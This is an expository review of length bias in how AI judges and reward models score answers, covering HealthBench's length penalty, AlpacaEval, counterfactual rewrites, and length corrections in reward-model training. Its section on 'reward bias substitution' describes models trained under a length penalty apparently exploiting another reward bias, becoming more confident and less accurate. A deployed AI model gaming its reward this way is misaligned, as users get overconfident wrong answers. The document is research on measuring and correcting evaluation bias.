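HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well AI systems handle conversations about health. An AI grader checks each answer against a list of criteria from physicians, and the score is the number of points earned as a share of the positive points available. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 version with 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations, also charges for length:

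adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (characters − 2,000).

On a scale from 0 to 100, this adjustment is 1.47 points for every 500 characters. Answers longer than 2,000 characters lose points, and shorter ones gain them. Meeting a criterion worth 10% of the available points would offset the penalty for about 3,400 extra characters.

Whether the length penalty is right depends on its purpose. If it accounts for clinicians' reading time, it is a value judgement, and researchers can check it by asking clinicians how much extra reading a useful point is worth. If it is meant to remove undeserved credit from long answers, it needs evidence that the grader gives such credit.

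Estimating a length penalty from the scores themselves has the same problem. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, the slope of score on length was equivalent to 2.9 points per 500 characters, about twice the HealthBench Professional penalty, though on a different test. That slope includes the effect of extra content, so subtracting it penalizes long answers for being more complete.

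In that case, the adjustment made little difference to the ranking. The order of the ten models stayed the same for scenarios based on laboratory records. For standardized scenarios, the adjusted and unadjusted rankings had a correlation of 0.93, and Kimi-K3 replaced Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro in second place.

### When a gain shrinks from 10.0 points to 4.6

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained six language models on medical questions and answers. All six then scored higher on HealthBench and wrote longer answers. As a sensitivity check, the researchers applied the length penalty from HealthBench Professional to the HealthBench scores. The last column of the table divides the unadjusted gain by the added length.

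| Model before medical training | Added characters | Gain | Gain after adjustment | Gain per 500 added characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 1,810 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Apertus-8B | 3,380 | 16.1 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 2,030 | 15.0 | 9.1 | 3.7 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 2,301 | 3.5 | −3.3 | 0.8 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 2,509 | 15.3 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 760 | 0.8 | −1.4 | 0.5 |

A gain remains positive after the adjustment only if it exceeds 1.47 points per 500 added characters, so the result depends heavily on this coefficient. OpenAI's coefficient for HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, is 3.92 points per 500 characters. On that subset, Apertus-70B also gained 10.0 points, with 1,355 more characters. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used the 1.47 coefficient there too, which left a gain of 6.0 points. With the 3.92 coefficient, the gain would become a loss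 of about 0.6 points.

Most of the points that the adjustment removed from Apertus-70B's score probably reflected substance. For that model and the three others with large gains, scores on completeness criteria rose by 18.8 to 31.6 points, and scores on accuracy criteria by 4 to 7. Padding should not satisfy a criterion that requires a particular warning or dose, although an AI grader might score long answers too highly. But a longer answer can also meet more criteria by covering everything that might be relevant, which makes the important advice harder to find. Scores for communication quality fell for four of the six models.

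A separate test supports the view that Apertus-70B's answers improved. On 516 clinical cases, three AI judges compared the model's answers from before and after the training, and the newer answers had a win rate of 89.7%. One judge's preference was almost unrelated to the relative length of the two answers, and another's leaned slightly toward the shorter one.

For OLMo-2-32B, preference rose with relative length, but the model still had the largest gain under the fixed length penalty. The penalty depends only on the number of characters, so it is the same whether or not a model's extra text was useful.

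The larger length penalty for HealthBench Hard can also reverse a ranking. One medical model with 31 billion parameters led GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.3 points before the adjustment and trailed it by 16.0 afterwards. Its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged about 1,700. Medical training had improved the model most on awareness of context and on completeness, so at least some of the points it lost were for content that physicians wanted.

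### The objection that short answers leave things out

Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) argue in *MDIA* that a per-character penalty can lower an answer's score for including contraindications, caveats and references that a clinician needs. They work for TietAI, which develops MDIA, a system in which several AI agents answer clinical questions together. MDIA's long answers were losing points on HealthBench Professional.

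They responded by capping answers at about 3,000 characters, with an instruction to cut wordiness but never content. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. The score rose from 61.66 to 62.72 with GPT-5.4 as the grader but fell from 67.71 to 65.85 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 1,594 characters saved should have reduced the length penalty by about 4.7 points. The GPT-5.4 score rose by only 1.1, so the answers must have lost about 3.6 points of credit for meeting the physicians' criteria. Cruz and Rey-Blanco conclude that the cap preserved the clinical content, because the number of answers scoring zero fell slightly, from 83 to 80, but that count misses answers that lost useful content and still scored above zero.

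The missing text had added about 1.1 points per 500 characters, so it was not all padding. Cutting it still raised the adjusted score, because the length penalty was 1.47 points per 500 characters. Whether clinicians were better off with the shorter answers depends on whether the lost 3.6 points were for something like a drug interaction, which could matter more than the time saved, or for background facts that might not matter at all.

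Cruz and Rey-Blanco suggest that clinicians check how quality changes with length, and that the length penalty exclude references and supplementary material. They also suggest testing whether quality levels off as length increases. If it does, a constant penalty per character would be wrong at some lengths.

### Matching the specification to the question

| Question | Specification | What has to be true |
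|---|---|---|
| How much does the score change when a writer adds the attribute and lets the length follow? | Leave length out and control for whatever causes both the attribute and the score | The analyst has measured those common causes |
| How much does the score change when the attribute replaces other text? | Include length in a suitable shape, or match on it | Nothing unmeasured affects both length and the score, or both the attribute and the score |
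| How much does the answer depend on the treatment of length? | Report the estimates with and without length | Omitted quality does not distort both estimates |
| Does length matter more for some requests than for others? | Give each type of prompt its own length coefficient | The types come from the prompts, and each has enough answers |
| Does the concentration of an attribute matter? | Use a density and also include length | The judge responds to the rate and not to the number |
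| Do words beyond what quality explains earn credit? | Use quality and excess length | The quality rating is accurate, and quality determines length |
| What would the scores be if length earned nothing on average? | Subtract a locally fitted curve | Longer answers are on average no better |
| Could unmeasured quality explain the result? | Run a sensitivity analysis | The analyst can judge how strongly quality is related to the attribute at a fixed length |
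| Does the judge reward length more than people do? | Regress the judge's score minus the human score on length | People give length the right amount of credit, on the same scale |
| Is the extra content worth the extra reading? | Charge a fixed price per character | The price reflects what a reader's time is worth |

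## Experiments that change length and content separately

In an earlier example, three causal stories fitted the same regression but predicted different effects on the score from adding detail or padding. Making each edit and scoring the results would therefore distinguish between the stories, which no regression on the original answers could do.

Both versions of an edited response come from the same draft, so the prompt, the writer's knowledge and everything else that shaped the draft can't explain a difference in their scores. But the edit may change more than the researcher intended.

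### More words or more information?

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the quality a judge sees in an answer is the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer, which depends on features such as correctness and consistency but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which rises when an answer adds varied content but not when it repeats itself. In GPT-4's answers, information mass rose with word count.

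To test this, they had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's instructions in different styles. GPT-4 also judged each answer against its usual answer, so a win rate of 50% means no preference.

One set of experiments varied desirability while keeping information mass as constant as possible. The normal answer copied three times won less than half of the comparisons, although it was three times as long. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details did much worse than the normal ones, as did biased, inconsistent, illogical and toxic answers.

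In the other set, Hu and colleagues asked for more or less information, much as AlpacaEval's own verbosity prompts do. Concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons and detailed ones won 65.8%. With human evaluators, the figures were 10.8% and 61.6%. They conclude that length affects the win rate mainly by adding information.

The copied answers are good evidence that GPT-4 does not simply prefer the longer text. They don't show that length is irrelevant once information is fixed, because repeating an answer three times is an obvious defect, and the copies would still lose if the judge gave a small bonus for length and a large penalty for repetition. The unrelated details were also a defect. Neither experiment tested the mild padding that language models more often produce, such as a restated question or a closing summary. The requests for concise and detailed answers changed length and information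 together, so they can't separate the effects of the two. Entropy also does not distinguish a useful fact from a useless one.

Hu and colleagues also used ten reward models to score concise, normal and detailed answers. All ten gave detailed answers the highest average score and concise answers the lowest. They present this as length bias, but by their own argument the detailed answers contained more information and may have deserved their scores.

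### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues then built AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval in which the baseline answer is about as long as the answer being tested. GPT-4 wrote baseline answers in five length ranges, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000, and each test answer is compared with the baseline in the same range. These comparisons provide a check on the regression used in length-controlled AlpacaEval, which estimates the win rate at equal length. The table shows win rates in percent for GPT-4 under three instructions.

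| Instruction | GPT-4 judge, usual baseline | Length-controlled by regression | GPT-4 judge, baseline of similar length | Human evaluators, baseline of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 16.0 | 35.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| Be detailed | 65.8 | 54.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

Hu and colleagues criticise the regression because it gives concise answers a win rate of 35.2%, 24 points above the 10.8% from human evaluators. But those evaluators compared concise answers with the usual, longer baseline, so the two figures measure different things. It is fairer to compare the regression's estimates with the same judge's win rates against a baseline of similar length. By that standard, the regression's estimate is about 7 points too high for the concise answers and about 8 too low for the answers in the last row. A length coefficient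 inflated by credit for content would produce this pattern.

The check is approximate because two answers in the same length range can differ by almost 200 words, and an answer that GPT-4 wrote to fit a range may be better or worse than one it would write freely.

Direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, also showed a smaller benefit when measured against baselines of similar length. The training lengthened the answers of TÜLU 2 70B, an open model, from 184 to 267 words on average. The model's win rate rose by 8.3 points against the usual baseline and by 7.0 points against baselines of similar length, so most of the improvement did not depend on writing longer answers than the baseline.

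### Rewriting twice

A language model that lengthens an answer will often tidy it as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o corrected typos even when they told it to change nothing but the attribute under study. A comparison of the original with the rewrite then includes the reward for better spelling. Their solution is to have GPT-4o reverse the first rewrite and to compare the two rewrites with each other:

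- For an answer that was short: R(lengthened) − R(lengthened, then shortened)
- For an answer that was long: R(shortened, then lengthened) − R(shortened)

The estimated effect of length is the average difference in score between the two rewrites of each answer. If tidying adds e points to any rewritten text, the lengthened version of a short answer scores higher than the original by the effect of length plus e. Both rewrites' scores include e, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

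One example in the paper is a forum answer about video games, written mostly in lower case. ArmoRM, a reward model, gave the original 0.117, a longer rewrite 0.155, and a version that GPT-4o then shortened again 0.147. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 when the longer rewrite is compared with the original, but 0.007 when it is compared with the shortened rewrite. Across the eight randomly chosen answers in the set, the average estimates are 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect, but they show how much of an apparent length effect can come from GPT-4o tidying the text as it rewrites.

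Reber and colleagues tested the method by estimating the effect of a film review's first letter, which should not affect its reward. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. One misspelled review scored −7.6, rose to −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, and stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o restored the vowel. The single-rewrite estimate therefore made vowels appear to lower the reward. So did the naive estimate, which is the average score of reviews that begin with a vowel minus the average of those that don't. Both errors grew as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

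In a second test, Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of length on scores from a classifier that rates how positive a text is. Length should not affect these scores. The team selected about 9,000 film reviews so that positive reviews were increasingly likely to be long. The naive estimate grew with this correlation. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, and the single-rewrite estimate was also small but drifted downwards.

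For real reward models, the naive estimates of the effect of length were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. They also compared FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM with a reward model from NCSOFT whose developers had tried to remove several biases, including length bias. The improvement on length looked larger in the naive estimates than in the double-rewrite estimates.

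The naive estimate has no control variables, though, so a poor result for it does not mean a regression with well-chosen controls would do as badly.

The method also suits some attributes better than others. Reber and colleagues prove that it is unbiased if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else. Corrected typos can meet the first condition. Changes in content probably can't when the attribute is length, because lengthening tends to add explanation and shortening tends to remove it. These changes don't cancel out, so the estimate combines the effect of extra words with the effect of the content GPT-4o adds. The small estimates are therefore more surprising, unless the added content made the answers worse, because they include a reward for that content.

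### Right and wrong answers to maths problems

Maths problems avoid part of this difficulty, because a right answer should score higher than a wrong one whatever their lengths. Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They had a small Llama model attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words.

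Five reward models compared the incorrect solution with each of the two correct ones. If a model's rankings depended only on correctness, it would do equally well in both comparisons. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each model ranked the correct solution higher.

| Reward model | Concise and correct | Verbose and correct | Difference (points) | Verbose and correct, after correction |
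|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 | 69.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 | 75.5 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, favours longer solutions. It could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when they were of similar length. Its 83.7% came from a test in which the correct solution was always longer, so it does not reflect any skill at maths. The test has no long wrong solutions, but DeBERTa would probably have scored those higher too.

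The four newer models overcorrect. Their developers trained them on data chosen to discourage a preference for long answers, and the models reject many correct solutions because those solutions had been expanded. The AllenAI model preferred the wrong solution in almost 44% of the verbose comparisons, up from 19%.

The expansion added content as well as length, because the small model that wrote it was told to include more explanation, thorough detail on each step and additional context. The newer models may therefore have given lower scores because of unnecessary explanation rather than length itself. Any mistakes the small model made in the extra steps would also be a legitimate reason for a lower score.

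The last column shows the result of a correction inside the reward models. Fein and colleagues took the difference between a model's average internal activity on verbose correct solutions and on concise ones, and removed that component from its activity. This brought the two accuracies closer together in all five models, although the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. For the newer models, accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than one point. The removed component may represent explanation as well as length, since the verbose solutions had more of both.

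The correction helped less when the reward models were used to choose among ordinary answers. With 64 candidates for each new maths question, the average accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Reward and length were already only weakly correlated among those candidates, with an average absolute correlation of 0.076.

### Reversing which answer is longer

Legal writing has no answer key, and better work is often longer because it covers more issues. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks at three quality levels (excellent, good and intermediate). The instructions set the level on six dimensions, including completeness, precision and nuance. Practising attorneys compared pairs of answers from different levels and preferred the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time.

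The higher-level answer was longer in all but about 11 of the 1,530 comparisons (99.3%), so a regression has almost no data for separating the effect of being better from the effect of being longer. The size of the length gap does not help much. The attorneys preferred the better answer in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest gaps in word count and 65.7% of those with the largest. An analyst might conclude that length hardly mattered to them.

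Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer. They kept the excellent answer and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one at the same quality level but with a higher word target. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the target was 1,400, so that the gap would be the same size in the other direction. Twelve of the original attorneys then judged 300 of the new pairs, each replacing a pair that the same attorney had already judged.

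| Comparison | Pairs | Excellent answer preferred, before | Excellent answer preferred, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop is 26.7 points, with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 41.1. The attorneys seem to have responded to which answer was longer, and much less to how much longer it was.

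Yang and colleagues divide the original preference with a simple model. Let d be the advantage of being the longer answer and q the advantage from everything else. Then

before = 0.5 + q + d

after = 0.5 + q − d.

Solving the two equations gives 13.3 points for d and 7.0 for q. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the excellent answers' original 20.3-point advantage over an even split. The 95% interval for this share is about 44% to 94%.

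They write that the decomposition "does not identify length bias separately from substantive quality." A longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis. Writing a new answer to meet a word target may also raise or lower its quality in other ways.

Suppose, in the model, that the extra space made the weaker answers better, and that this improvement alone took 10 points from the excellent answers. The estimate of d would then be 5 points too high, and the estimate of q 5 points too low. The correct values would be 8.3 for d and 12.0 for q, and length would account for 41% of the advantage, not 66%. If the new answers were instead worse by the same amount, because Claude had to fill space, length would account for 90%.

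The judges in this experiment were people. AI judges scored the original answers but not the reversed pairs, so the 66% may not apply to reward scores.

### Editing length and meaning in turn

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, made both kinds of edit to the same answers. They started from a collection of 699,000 preference pairs and sampled 50,000 in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini then produced two kinds of variant:

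- **Same content, different length.** The edits added or removed filler and repetition, paraphrased the text or changed its format.
- **Same length, different content.** The edits removed details, elaborated, replaced information or turned figurative language into literal statements.

Kim and colleagues sorted answers by token count into five ranges, from very short to very long, and treated those in the same range as equally long. For content, they trained a classifier to check whether two texts had the same meaning.

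Kim and colleagues used the first kind of variant to look for length bias in OpenLLaMA-3B, their reference reward model. Suppose the model scores a long answer A above a shorter answer B. If it scores B higher once A is shortened to B's length without changing its meaning, the original ranking probably depended on length. They called a pair length-biased when more than half of such edits reversed the ranking. This happened in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47.4%.

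The sample included only pairs in which the longer answer had won, so that figure is not an estimate for preference data in general. Some of the reversals may have nothing to do with length. When a reward model scores two answers almost equally, any rewording can reverse their order. Some of these edits also changed the formatting. Paraphrasing the answers without changing their length would have shown how often rewording alone reverses preferences.

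Kim and colleagues then retrained reward models on about 412,000 pairs built from both kinds of variant. One model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3% on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. That result is consistent with a model that no longer relies on length, but also with chance. On the chat questions in RewardBench, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, while gains in other categories left the average at about 50%. The retraining may have removed the model's main signal of quality without replacing it with a better one.

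Even so, a language model trained with this reward model had a higher win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat than one trained with the original (32.6% compared with 28.5%), and its answers were 45% shorter. This is hard to reconcile with a reward model that does no better than chance, unless the benchmarks miss something that matters in training.

### Does a change of length also change quality?

The studies disagree about how much judges reward length, partly because they made answers longer in different ways.

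| Study | How an answer became longer | What was meant to stay the same | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Copying it three times, or asking for detail | Information, for the copies only | GPT-4 and human evaluators |
| Reber and colleagues | GPT-4o rewrote it to be longer | Everything else | Reward models |
| Fein and colleagues | A small Llama model added explanation and context | Correctness | Reward models |
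| Yang and colleagues | Claude wrote a new answer to a higher word target | The instructions about quality | Attorneys |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini added filler, repeated or rephrased | Meaning | A reward model |

A judge that likes information and dislikes filler would appear to reward length in some of these experiments and to penalise it in others.

The common objection to all such experiments is that nobody can change an answer's length without also changing its quality. Adding 300 words means adding some content, and cutting 300 words may remove something useful. A change in score could then be a correct response to a change in quality.

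Reber and colleagues reply that the accidental changes cancel when both texts are rewrites. This removes the effect of tidying, but not the effect of content that is added only when an answer is lengthened. They also read samples of the rewrites and adjusted the instructions until the results looked right, which they acknowledge is a subjective judgment.

Kim and colleagues rely on their classifier to check that the variants meant to keep the same content did so, and it discarded fewer than 1% of them. Either GPT-4o-mini almost never changed the meaning, or the classifier missed small changes, such as a missing dose or date, that leave the overall meaning much the same.

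Fein and colleagues make a weaker assumption: that length should not make a wrong solution win, even if a verbose solution is not as good as a concise one. This is a convincing reply for problems with a known answer, but it does not extend to advice or essays. For those, Hu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues largely concede the objection. Hu and colleagues list among AdapAlpaca's limitations that expanding or shortening an answer to fit a length range may change its meaning or quality.

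The objection doesn't matter to a developer who wants to know what a model would gain by writing longer answers, because the extra content is part of the effect. But showing that a judge is biased requires measuring the quality of both versions independently. In the legal experiment, for example, a separate group of attorneys could have listed the correct and useful points in each weaker answer before and after Claude lengthened it. If the lists were about the same, it would be hard to explain most of the 26.7-point drop by anything except length.

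## What happens when length-adjusted scores are used in training

Developers can train a language model on length-adjusted scores or use them to choose the best of several answers. If the adjustment removes only undeserved credit for length, the resulting answers should be at least as good as those obtained with unadjusted scores. Training and selection therefore test the adjustment in a way that a regression on existing answers cannot, although answers could also get worse for other reasons.

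### What subtracting a slope does

Many corrections amount to fitting the reward as a linear function of length and other features, then subtracting the length term. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes this as a regression projection, not the removal of a causal effect. If we refit the regression to the adjusted scores for the same answers, the coefficient on length will be exactly zero and the others will stay the same. This would happen even if longer answers had deserved their higher scores, so the zero coefficient is not evidence that the correction removed a bias.

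Training also changes which answers the model writes. Lamparth and colleagues work through a case in which the reward is the sum of length, expressed confidence and quality, and only quality matters. If developers remove length from the reward and train equally hard, average quality changes in proportion to the negative of the correlation between length and quality in the starting model's answers. The correction therefore raises quality when that correlation is −0.5 and lowers it by the same amount when the correlation is +0.5. The data used to fit and check the correction are identical in both cases.

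A drop in quality after a length correction does not prove that the correction removed deserved credit. The length bonus may have been undeserved but still happened to steer the model toward better answers.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They scored the answers with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They did four training runs at each penalty level.

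| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free-form answers) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

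Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence about where they started, so the penalty caused the changes. The size of the drop on TriviaQA is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy under the larger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The changes under the smaller penalty were at or near the threshold of statistical significance.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which training exploits one bias more after a developer suppresses another. Hedges add words, and other studies have found that reward models score confident answers higher, so a model trained to be brief could earn more reward by dropping its hedges. But Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether confidence raised the reward for the trained models' answers.

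The gap between average confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA grew from 24 to 43 percentage points. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 added points, and higher confidence for the other 4. TriviaQA answers are usually a name or a short phrase, so a lack of room for detail does not explain the drop in accuracy. The models may have declined to answer more often, but the researchers did not measure this.

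The researchers chose a fixed coefficient for the penalty rather than estimating one from the reward model's scores. The experiment therefore shows that a length penalty can do harm, but not that a regression adjustment would have. An estimated coefficient might have been much smaller. Among a smaller Llama model's answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, this reward model's scores had a correlation of only 0.134 with length. If the standard deviations were 5 points for scores and 100 tokens for length, the slope would be about 0.7 points per 100 tokens, less than a tenth of the larger penalty.

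### Choosing answers with corrected scores

The same researchers also tested the post-hoc calibration described earlier, an estimated correction that nearly removed the pooled correlation between length and reward on AlpacaEval but not the within-prompt correlation. Five reward models each chose the best of 64 answers per prompt, with and without the correction.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval: within-prompt correlation, before and after | AlpacaEval: win rate of corrected choices | GSM8K: within-prompt correlation, before and after | GSM8K: accuracy, before and after |
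|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168, +0.048 | 50.4% | +0.297, +0.015 | 32.8%, 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061, −0.099 | 48.7% | +0.030, +0.146 | 71.5%, 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134, −0.065 | 50.1% | +0.022, +0.112 | 68.3%, 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065, −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005, +0.134 | 71.9%, 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088, −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024, +0.074 | 65.8%, 66.2% |

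The win rate compares the corrected choices with the uncorrected ones, so 50% means no difference. For all four newer reward models, the within-prompt correlation between length and corrected score was negative on AlpacaEval and positive on the maths problems of GSM8K. The positive correlations may come from differences in difficulty between problems. Harder problems probably lead to longer solutions and lower scores, so the fitted curve slopes downward, and subtracting it raises the scores of longer solutions relative to shorter ones for the same problem. If so, difficulty is a confounder that a within-prompt fit would have removed.

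The effects on AlpacaEval were small, and the size of the negative correlation did not predict them. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended with the most negative correlation and improved the most. The AlpacaEval win rate is also length-controlled, so it is not an independent check on a length correction. On GSM8K, which has an answer key, average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, mostly because of the AllenAI model.

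Lamparth and colleagues ran the same test on the correction that Fein and colleagues make inside the reward model. The corrected choices won between 51.5% and 54.4% of comparisons for four of the reward models, but only 46.2% for the AllenAI model. That model had slightly favoured shorter answers, and removing most of this preference made its choices worse by this measure.

### When the longer answer is the better one

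A uniform correction is most likely to do harm on prompts where people want a long answer. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, studied these prompts separately. As mentioned earlier, two common corrections more than doubled reward models' failure rate on them. Bu and colleagues then trained language models with the corrected rewards and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of a model trained on the uncorrected reward. That model's answers averaged 261 tokens. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives the results:

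| Correction | Average length (tokens) | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the training data by length | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| Separate out a length component and discard it | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Keep the length component, with a weight that depends on the prompt | 228 | 37% | 28% |

The third correction, Bu and colleagues' method, treats length as legitimate on some prompts. It was the only one of the three to beat the uncorrected reward. GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers cannot explain this win, because the losing answers were longer. But the third method also shortened the answers least, so it may have won because it made a smaller correction overall. Each result also comes from a single training run.

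In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) found similar problems when they changed how much each preference pair counted in training a reward model. They tested the resulting models on RM-Bench, which pairs better and worse answers written in different styles. The longer or more heavily formatted answer is the better one in its Easy comparisons and the worse one in its Hard comparisons.

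Their reward model started at 87.6% accuracy on Easy and 42.4% on Hard. One baseline weighted the training pairs using length alone. This reversed the original bias, leaving the reward model more accurate on Hard than on Easy. The baseline also lost much more accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, than their main method did.

The main method estimates how each training pair affects performance on Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons, then weights the pairs to reduce the gap between Easy and Hard. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard, fell by 14.0 on Easy, and fell by 1.5 on Normal, where both answers have the same style. The reward model therefore became less dependent on style without getting better at judging content.

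Accuracy fell most on harmless requests that a model should answer, dropping from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy comparisons. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of the loss to 2,112 training pairs in which a real answer was preferred to a refusal less than half as long. The method had given these pairs low weights, and restoring their normal weights reduced the loss from 44.1 points to 13.3. The better response in these pairs was longer because it answered the question, so discouraging length also discouraged answering.

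### Corrections that improved the trained model

In their original paper, Huang and colleagues used post-hoc calibration to correct reward scores, chose preference pairs with the corrected scores, and trained language models on those pairs with direct preference optimization. Compared with training on uncorrected scores, this raised length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates in all four combinations of language model and reward model they tried, by about 9.5 points for two Llama models and about 7 for two Gemma models. Training on uncorrected scores had lowered the average on eight other benchmarks, and the correction recovered part of that loss.

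The correction helped most when the reward model strongly favoured length, and otherwise changed the scores only slightly. This may be why it had so little benefit in the later test on newer reward models. When there is less length bias to remove, errors in the fitted curve matter more.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a correction that uses a small separate model to learn how reward varies with length. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, the correction raised length-controlled win rates and shortened answers in all seven settings tested. After direct preference optimization, scores also rose on MT-Bench and on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. Neither score adjusts for length, so these gains are better evidence than the length-controlled win rates that the answers improved.

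*Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 studies of ways to correct reward biases, including length bias. Quality fell in at least one setting in five of them, counting the new tests of the corrections by Huang and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues. Twelve others reported improvements in the trained or selected answers, but none of the 30 measured whether the answers had become more confident.

### Letting quality decide the direction

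In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) try to shorten answers without letting length outweigh quality. In GRPO and similar methods, an answer's advantage is its score minus the average for its group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting a length penalty from the scores can reverse an advantage's sign.

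Suppose four answers to one prompt have the scores below, and the penalty is 0.2 points per 100 words.

| Words | Score | Advantage | Advantage with the penalty | Advantage with Weng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.0 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| 400 | 6.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 plus a bonus |
| 200 | 6.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 100 | 6.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

With the penalty, training discourages the second-best answer and encourages one of the two worst. Weng and colleagues' method, QGLAS, computes the advantages from quality scores alone. It then gives a bonus to answers with a positive advantage that are shorter than the average for that group, here 450 words. The bonus is larger when the answers in that group are closer in quality.

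The table compares QGLAS with GR³ and GRLC, two methods that include length in the reward itself. It gives average scores on three benchmarks, covering instruction following, difficult prompts and creative writing.

| Training | Qwen3-4B: score | Qwen3-4B: tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash: score | GLM-4.7-Flash: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.46 | 3,792 | 42.95 | 6,571 |
| Quality only | 32.04 | 4,207 | 60.30 | 7,199 |
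| GR³ | 29.20 | 2,824 | 55.14 | 4,780 |
| GRLC | 29.14 | 2,877 | 54.80 | 4,935 |
| QGLAS | 32.28 | 2,845 | 60.03 | 4,904 |

All three methods cut response length by about 30%. QGLAS kept 102.0% and 98.4% of the improvement from quality-only training, while the other two kept 68.3% to 75.5%.

Sign reversals explain part of the difference. On stored answers, GR³ reversed the sign of 11.7% of advantages when the scores were finely graded, but only 0.3% when the researchers converted them to pass or fail. In training runs on Qwen3-4B, GR³ kept about 75% of the improvement, and three ways of repairing the reversals raised that share to between 80% and 87%. The size of the bonus also matters, since a version of QGLAS with a fixed-strength bonus never reversed a sign but kept only 82% of the improvement.

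Weng and colleagues' main experiments used the same reward model as Lamparth and colleagues' training experiment. Their models' output became about 30% shorter with little loss of measured quality, compared with a 17% reduction in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. The two results are compatible because Weng and colleagues did not test factual accuracy or confidence. Their token counts also include the models' reasoning as well as the final answers, so much of the reduction may have come from the reasoning.

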